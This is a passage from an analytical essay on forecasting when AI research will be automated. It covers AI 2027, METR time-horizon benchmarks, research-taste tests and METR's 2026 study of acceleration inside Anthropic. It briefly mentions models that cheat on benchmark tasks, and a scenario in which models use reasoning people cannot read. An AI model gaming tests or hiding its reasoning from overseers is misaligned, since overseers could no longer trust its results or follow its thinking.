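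When a commenter, Thane, asked Kokotajlo to compare the two scenarios, he replied that AI 2027 felt more speculative to him than his 2021 scenario had when he wrote it. In 2021 he was forecasting ordinary growth in AI capabilities and its effects on society. AI 2027 does that for about two years, and then an intelligence explosion begins. He also said that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to watch the right things while few others do, and then extrapolate simply. The 2021 scenario's accuracy, which impressed many readers, is therefore good evidence that he can pick the right trends, but much weaker evidence that he is right about takeoff, where there is no trend to extend.

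### Working backwards from Anthropic's date

The clearest example of reasoning from an end state back to the present comes from a sceptic. In March 2025 Anthropic published recommendations to the White House science office, with a blog post in which it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt examined this forecast in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

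Greenblatt first established what Anthropic was predicting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such an AI could do virtually all AI research, most remote scientific research and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He proposed that the forecast would be clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027.

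Anthropic's confidence was less clear. The blog post said "we expect", but the submission itself said only that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Amodei's original essay had given 2026 as the earliest plausible date and said it might take much longer. Greenblatt interpreted Anthropic's forecast as a probability of about 50%.

Anthropic had given few intermediate predictions, so he derived some. He assumed that training of a powerful AI would finish at the start of March 2027 and that progress would be fairly smooth, without one huge breakthrough. He based the stages and their relative timing on the AI 2027 scenario, in which he judged that the equivalent of powerful AI appears in September 2027. He estimated that real AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI, but Anthropic's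 date left only 17, so he shortened every stage to roughly 60% of its length. In his version, the superhuman coder comes about three and a half months before powerful AI, instead of six.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI would do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | The starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Complete most tasks that take an engineer a day, while people write very little code by hand |
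| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Complete most two-week tasks, and usually succeed at hard, self-contained projects such as writing efficient software to run a large model on a different kind of chip |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Complete most tasks that take many months and 90% of those that take a few weeks, in effect replacing a junior research engineer |
| October or November 2026 | | Usually succeed at huge, easily checked projects, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch |
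| December 2026 | | Do all or virtually all research engineering, much faster than people |
| February 2027 | | Do all or virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Meet the full description of powerful AI |

A threefold speedup here means AI is as valuable to the company as having all its research engineers work three times faster, including at design work and meetings.

In the derivation, the length of task that AI usually completes goes from one day to two weeks between March and June 2026. That is a tenfold increase in working time, so the doubling time would have to be less than a month. AI 2027 reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had found doubling times of seven months for 2019 to 2024 and four months since then. Extending METR's trend, Greenblatt expected AI at the end of 2026 to complete about half of METR's 16-hour test tasks, and he thought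 that tasks inside companies would be harder.

Mainly for this reason, he put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He expected December 2026 to look like the table's entry for March 2026. He also thought that even if AI did all the engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not, because getting there from automated engineering might take one to four years instead of three months.

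The intermediate dates let people with opposing views test those views before the deadline. Greenblatt said in advance that if events matched the table through June 2026, he would shift aggressively towards earlier dates. His probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from 6% to perhaps 15%, though his median date would still be the start of 2031. If 2026 instead went as he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit its forecast was wrong and give more weight to measured trends.

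Anthropic never endorsed the steps in this test, and Greenblatt took their spacing from AI 2027, so his timeline isn't an independent check on that scenario. A sudden breakthrough could produce powerful AI on time without the earlier signs, but he considered this unlikely because he thought breakthroughs that large happen roughly once a decade.

### Does the detail make the forecast less likely?

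A detailed story is easy to imagine, which makes it persuasive, but each added event can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. People who judge the detailed version more likely than the simple one commit the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%. Writing the scenario forwards, one period at a time, doesn't avoid the problem, because each period depends on all the earlier ones.

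AI 2027 acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures. It argues that the detail exposes questions and connections that an abstract forecast would miss, and lets readers judge years later who was right. Kokotajlo made a similar defence in 2021, when he invited anyone who later faulted his story to produce one from the same year that was equally detailed and more accurate.

A better reply is that the date doesn't depend on most of the details. For example, OpenBrain's models acquire a form of memory and reasoning that people can't read, called neuralese. AI 2027 notes that other developments could have much the same effect on the story if this one doesn't happen. Similarly, a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027 even if China never stole OpenBrain's model weights. The probability of superhuman AI by a given year is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories in which it arrives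 by then, so it can be high even if each story is very unlikely.

This reply doesn't apply to the steps that every fast path has to include. To get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence within a year, an AI company must cross all three gaps quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this properly by giving each gap a distribution and simulating the total, which is why their interval extends beyond 2100. A reader who remembers only the story misses how uncertain the forecast is.

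### Why 2027?

Another objection is that the scenario used its authors' most likely single year, which was earlier than most of their medians. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In July 2025 the group revised its timelines model, which made the median date a year and a half later. In November it added a note to the website to correct the impression that it knew when general AI would arrive.

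A story has to be set at some particular time, and the most likely year is a defensible choice. It also doesn't undermine the takeoff calculation, which is explicitly conditional. But a single date, especially one in the title, gives readers a poor idea of the authors' overall view, and someone planning for AI needs the rest of the distribution too. Several scenarios with different dates, each with a probability, would have made that view clearer.

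### The slowest step

The most technical objection concerns the multipliers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace, the whole process is only 10 times faster. On this reasoning, a multiplier of 25 requires that no more than 4% of today's work stays at its old speed. A multiplier of 250 allows 0.4%, and 2,000 allows 0.05%.

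Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of this, which is why they estimate that a 100-fold speedup in coding would speed up research only fivefold. Their main reply is that Amdahl's law assumes the work stays the same. Suppose that setting up and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. The law would then limit the gain to a factor of two. But if AI chose experiments that taught researchers three times as much, progress could be three times as fast even if AI saved no time.

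That answers the objection in principle. But because chips still limit the number of experiments, the large multipliers depend on how far AI's research taste can exceed that of the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement. They argue that taste varies widely among researchers, with no sign of levelling off at the top, and that humans are unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence. Their evidence is mostly the survey of eight friends, the high salaries of top researchers and their impressions from conversations with people at AI companies. Nobody has measured superhuman research taste, so the size of this effect remains a guess.

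Greenblatt's estimates for the period before full automation suggest a stronger bottleneck. In his 2025 post, he thought that making engineers effectively 10 times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. In a later Redwood Research post about Anthropic's Mythos model, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated that making all the company's staff four times faster would speed up progress by 75%. The gain is similar despite the smaller staff speedup because the second estimate covers researchers as well as engineers.

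These figures are for AI progress as a whole, including gains from more computing power, while the supplement's multipliers cover software alone. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal progress to computing power and half to software. With that split, a 1.7-fold overall speedup means software improves about 2.4 times as fast, roughly half the supplement's figure for a superhuman coder. Both estimates could be right, since a superhuman coder speeds up coding by much more than a factor of 10. But if Greenblatt is right, AI would speed up its own development only modestly before that milestone, and most of the acceleration would have to come after it.

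## Trends in public benchmark scores

Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's date mainly because of a trend in METR's published test results. Trends like this are the main bottom-up evidence that people outside AI companies can check. They show how fast AI is improving at tasks that a computer can score.

### How METR measures time horizons

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI abilities in human terms. The tasks they use to measure it come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success.

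METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates instead. It then runs the AI six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task's length, t:

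p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(H/t)))

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve, at the length where it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI spends on them. When an AI succeeds at a two-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

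### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ so much

Setting p to 0.8 in the formula gives an 80% horizon that is ln(4)/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6, so the gap is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of less than five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

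The curve is this flat partly because tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the gap between the two horizons therefore comes from tasks the AI can't do even with more attempts.

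If AI's time horizon doubles every 131 days and the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, AI reaches 80% success at a given task length about ten months after it reaches 50%. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates. A forecaster who requires 80% success should predict a later date, but has no reason to expect slower progress.

### How fast horizons have grown

The original paper put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. In January METR (2026) published version 1.1 of the test, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the new tasks changed the estimated growth rate.

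| Models released | Doubling time, original test | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth over two years at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | About 300-fold |

The first row barely changes because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other rows, progress looks faster because older models did worse on the new set of tasks and recent ones did better. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The measured pace therefore depends on the choice of tasks, though it depends more on the choice of period.

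*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, describes the recent pace as tenfold growth a year. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can't keep doing so once that share is large.

Results from early 2026 showed no slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier on the same version of the test. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached a little over three hours.

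In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached the upper limit of what the test could measure, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the AI fails, and the best models now fail few. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them. Even for the weaker Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

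*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, written in April, predicted that METR's intervals would be too wide to show whether Mythos was better than Opus 4.6. It also cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, in which Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer weeks, far longer than the model's 12-hour horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can still succeed at some much longer tasks, and rewriting an existing program is unusually well specified. One such success can't replace a varied set of long tasks.

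### Estimating horizons from other benchmarks

One way around the shortage of long tasks is to infer the horizon from a model's scores elsewhere. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, it fits a curve that relates a model's expected score to its general capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. As Epoch AI explained when it announced the index, a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models score poorly on it. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old one stops distinguishing the best models.

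An ECI value means little by itself, but it closely tracks the logarithm of METR's horizon. In December 2025 Aigazine, a news site, reported that the index explained 92% of the variation in METR's results. Even so, Epoch AI's method predicted horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2, well below METR's figures of 5.3 hours and about 6. These errors are roughly one doubling, or a few months of progress, which matters when comparing two models but much less for a forecast several years ahead.

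Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI, called AECI, which also uses its own unpublished benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values from a chart Anthropic published and finds an even closer fit with METR's 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.7, it predicts horizons of 18.8 hours at 50% success and 2.6 hours at 80%, a ratio of about seven instead of the usual five. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25, and all the earlier AECI values changed slightly, so *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* had to re-estimate the relationship between AECI and time horizon.

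Conversions from benchmark scores to time horizons are hardest to check for the most capable models, where forecasters need them most. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used combined benchmark scores to predict a 16-hour horizon for Mythos before METR had tested it. But METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, so they can't distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. Above that level, predictions are only extrapolations from weaker models.

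### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Real projects have vague goals, involve other people, and often can't be scored automatically. METR found that AI did worse on its messier tasks. In a later study, performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans also come from people new to the project, who are slower than people who know it well. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

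The gap's effect on timelines depends on whether it is stable. If AI's time horizon on messy work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, and both double every 131 days, AI reaches any given horizon on messy work about 14 months later, which is a modest correction to a forecast. If AI improves more slowly at messy work, the delay keeps growing, and a forecast based on the benchmark trend could be years too optimistic. METR's tests can't show which is happening. Measurements inside AI companies, where the messy work happens, are a better guide.

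It's also unclear what horizon would count as human-level, let alone superhuman. METR defines the horizon by a fixed success rate, but people fail at long tasks too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead estimates the task length at which people start to outperform the AI. For Claude Opus 4.5, this is the figure in the title, which is more than 800,000 years. If well-paid experts would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the estimate falls to 36 minutes. The estimates differ so much because the human and AI success curves run close together, so a small change in either can greatly shift the point where they cross.

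The estimated date of human-level performance changes much less, from early 2026 to late 2026, because AI is improving quickly. Either date would apply only to this set of tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single horizon can define superhuman AI in general.

### Clark's argument from public data

In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help. He gave a 30% chance for 2027. He relied mainly on public benchmarks of skills that AI research requires, but also used METR's time horizons.

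| Benchmark | Task | Early result | Best result by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in software projects | 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 past machine learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models by further training | | 25–28%, against 51% for versions made by human experts |
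| Anthropic's training test | Speed up the code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster |

For comparison, Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make that training code four times faster.

Clark concluded that AI could already automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering. He argued that AI research mostly needs engineering. Researchers occasionally have an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Mostly they make a working system larger, find out what breaks and fix it. Even an AI without original ideas could therefore improve itself, though more slowly than one that had them.

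Clark didn't expect a model to train its successor as early as 2027, because he thought this would still take some creativity, and AI had not yet shown much. One of his examples was a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one of them mildly interesting. If no AI had trained its successor by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

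Clark chose these probabilities by judging how much of the job remained and how soon AI might do it, rather than calculating them from the benchmark scores. Someone else could look at the same table and choose 20% or 80%. Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the combined trend. Combining benchmarks helps with flaws that differ between them, but not with flaws they share. One shared limitation is that nearly all of these tests have a score that a computer can calculate.

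His milestone is also easier than superhuman AI. A model could train a successor without being as good as the best human researchers, especially if it mostly repeats known methods. It could also be weak at unrelated work, in which case it would not qualify as TED-AI. In October Clark described a new test of what people can infer from pictures and video clips. People score 93% on it, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scores about 54%.

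In the same issue of the newsletter, *Import AI 476*, he changed his mind and said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He gave no new probability. His May figures reach 50% during 2028, so he may now put the chance for 2027 above 50%, or he may only mean that 2027 is the most likely year.

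Both of his reasons concern creativity. The first was that AI had improved rapidly at mathematics since his essay. *Import AI 480* later added to the evidence for this, reporting that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008, on the third day of its run. This is strong evidence that AI can find ideas that experts missed. But a proof-checking program can confirm a proof at once, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction is valuable. The second reason was a new test of research taste.

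### TasteVal

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to estimate the value of research taste from a survey of friends. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it directly in *TasteVal*. They built eight new tasks that resemble work at leading AI companies, such as selecting training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. To separate taste from coding ability, they had the model under test design experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code.

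Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had at least two attempt each task. The experts used the same coding model and had the same limits of 40 hours of computation on a single H100 chip and 120 hours in total. The researchers paid them to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best attempt at each task as the human baseline.

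The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

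The final scores improved much more slowly. Each model's improvement over a weak starting solution, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Diminishing returns may explain the difference. If an expert's score barely rises during the last 20 hours, a slightly better model can match it in half the time, so a small gain in quality produces a large gain in the multiplier. Forecasts that use the three-month doubling time to predict better discoveries, rather than cheaper ones, rely on the more favourable of the two measures.

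When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This result assumes that their test reflects taste in frontier research and that the recent trend continues. They call the substitution naive, and the recent trend covers less than a year.

TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem, which is a large part of what makes a researcher valuable. Its tasks have quick feedback and easily verified results, and all the experiments fit on one chip. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, because Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can learn the answers.

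Models did less well on two other tests. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts. This task is closer to choosing a research problem, although agreement with experts doesn't prove that a choice was right. In FrontierML, described in *Import AI 481*, an AI has to carry out 21 machine learning projects from start to finish on a small budget. With $200 per project, Claude Opus 5.5, which had beaten the experts at designing experiments on TasteVal, improved the average score by 58.8 points, compared with 66.1 for a human researcher. The researcher gained 56 points with only $10 per project.

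## Measurements from inside AI companies

Public benchmarks leave out most of the work AI companies do, and they can't include models that the companies use internally but haven't released. In November 2026, METR published a study of this work and these models after spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have also released figures on how often AI completes the tasks their researchers give it. These bottom-up measurements are much closer than any public test to what the AC and SAR milestones describe, but outsiders can check far less of the evidence.

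### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon end it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

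Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. It includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the agents' spending on them
- past data on the efficiency of algorithms and the strength of models, both in pretraining (learning to predict text) and in reinforcement learning
- training compute, headcount, and which staff were behind which advances
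- the amount of code written, and spending on running AI agents
- internal surveys, documents on research that AI had done by itself, and about 15 interviews

Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that, overall, Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project held this view, but they disagreed about parts of the evidence and were less sure what it implied for broader, vaguer work.

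The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. If that relationship still holds for models this capable, the faster growth would shorten a four-month doubling time to about two months.

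That interval reflects only the statistical noise in one way of fitting the trend. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean some of its recent growth isn't real. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would mean the industry's scores don't reflect Anthropic's progress well.

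METR also lists ways it could be wrong in either direction. AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world capabilities.

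### What the unreleased models added

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above the earlier trend, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. That put Mythos about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it, but Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, so its score was little evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. As Zvi concedes, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate.

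The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If there was a single jump of five months, Anthropic stays five months ahead of the old trend. If its models keep improving 1.9 times as fast as that trend, its lead grows by almost eleven months every year.

METR was able to add three newer models to the comparison, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

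The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The new models matter more because they show that scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which is hard to explain as a single jump. They also show that public evidence can lag by months, since a forecaster who used only released models in October was missing a model that had finished training in July.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

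If AI caused the acceleration, better AI could cause more of it, as in the feedback models of Davidson and others, whereas an acceleration with other causes might stop when those causes do. The threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy also depends on the cause. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and there must be a plausible case that the cause is automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks it already has.

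METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's additional help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. But the overall acceleration is uncertain, so AI's contribution is too. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, the same 80% would mean that AI adds only 24% to the old rate of progress. If it were 3 times, AI would add 160%.

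METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though that explanation seemed plausible in the spring. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and might be about five times larger. Anthropic could have made one unusually large increase in training compute, bringing forward progress that would otherwise have come later. He also considered that Mythos might be a fluke, or that Anthropic was catching up after being behind on the ECI.

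METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. One may be the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested several curves against data from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress. On those three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

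Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, a little after the middle of METR's baseline period. The baseline therefore averages about eleven months of slower progress and eight months of faster progress. If Epoch AI's ratio held for Anthropic, continuing at the faster rate would look like an acceleration of 1.4 to 1.6 times. Counting the one-off jump as part of the baseline would lower this figure. This rough calculation suggests that a good part of a twofold acceleration could come from a new training method that people invented.

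### Rising inputs

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue more broadly that rising inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because training compute is only one input. A company also hires researchers, buys data and runs experiments, and it can increase any of these faster than it increases the size of its training runs.

In the equation for research progress from the section on theoretical models, software improves faster when research effort grows more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If training compute normally provides half of all progress and keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.9 times as fast. If doubling research effort doubles the pace, Anthropic would need 2.8 times the research effort that the old pace would have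 required by now. This could come from more people and experiments, from AI that does research, or from both.

METR reasons similarly. Before the study, it considered a large acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on compute. Other inputs would probably have to grow a lot to produce one. Its finding that AI was the main cause is consistent with this reasoning if AI labour is the input that grew.

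When Anthropic spends more on running AI agents, an economist can reasonably record the spending as an increase in inputs, while METR can reasonably record it as research done by AI. The definition doesn't change how fast the models improve, but it matters for the forecast. Extra agents bought with a growing budget will stop multiplying when the budget stops growing, whereas agents that become more capable for the same money can keep accelerating research.

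The accounts are also consistent if they describe different periods. METR attributes much of the acceleration in late 2025 to causes other than AI and thinks AI's contribution has grown since. An analysis of the whole year would find a larger role for ordinary inputs than an analysis of October 2026 alone.

A real conflict remains only if people, experiments and data explain most of the acceleration as it stood in October. METR's central guess attributes about a fifth of it to them, though if AI caused "a majority", they could account for anything up to half. Settling this would require comparing figures for Anthropic's staff, experiments and agent spending with how much each contributed. METR saw data on all of these, but readers can't check how it weighed them. Until they can, the attribution to AI deserves much less confidence than the finding that progress sped up.

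### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study. METR was allowed to disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including material that METR's conclusions depended on.

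The benchmark trend and METR's overall judgements remain, but the evidence behind the attribution to AI and the analysis of bottlenecks are mostly missing. METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Readers can't see which details led to those changes.

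METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR both to report honestly and to weigh conflicting evidence well. Honest reporting would have been enough if METR had seen one decisive number.

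Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that development could accelerate further.

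His argument is reasonable for a list of techniques but weaker for summary figures, such as the growth in research staff, because these would help outsiders separate the possible causes without revealing any techniques.

METR's access let it correct Anthropic's public account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration under way.

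### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the benchmark trend shows. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly, without working anything out, and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic on similar grounds when reviewing the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about using its models. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated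 answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the assessment covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not Mythos Preview.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The later study made this objection more important. According to METR, Anthropic's research was accelerating in October mainly because AI was assisting people rather than working autonomously.

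The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them 3 times faster, but median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. People can finish a task in a third of the time and still produce much less than three times the value, for instance because the task wasn't worth much. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they were thinking of earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual gains.

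Experiments avoid self-reports but have become harder to run. METR has been trying to measure AI's effect on software developers by comparing tasks where they are allowed to use it with tasks where they are not. METR (2026) quotes a participant who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. If many developers do this, the experiment misses the tasks where AI helps most and underestimates the gain. Self-reports probably overestimate it, so the true figure could lie anywhere in a wide range between the experimental and self-reported estimates.

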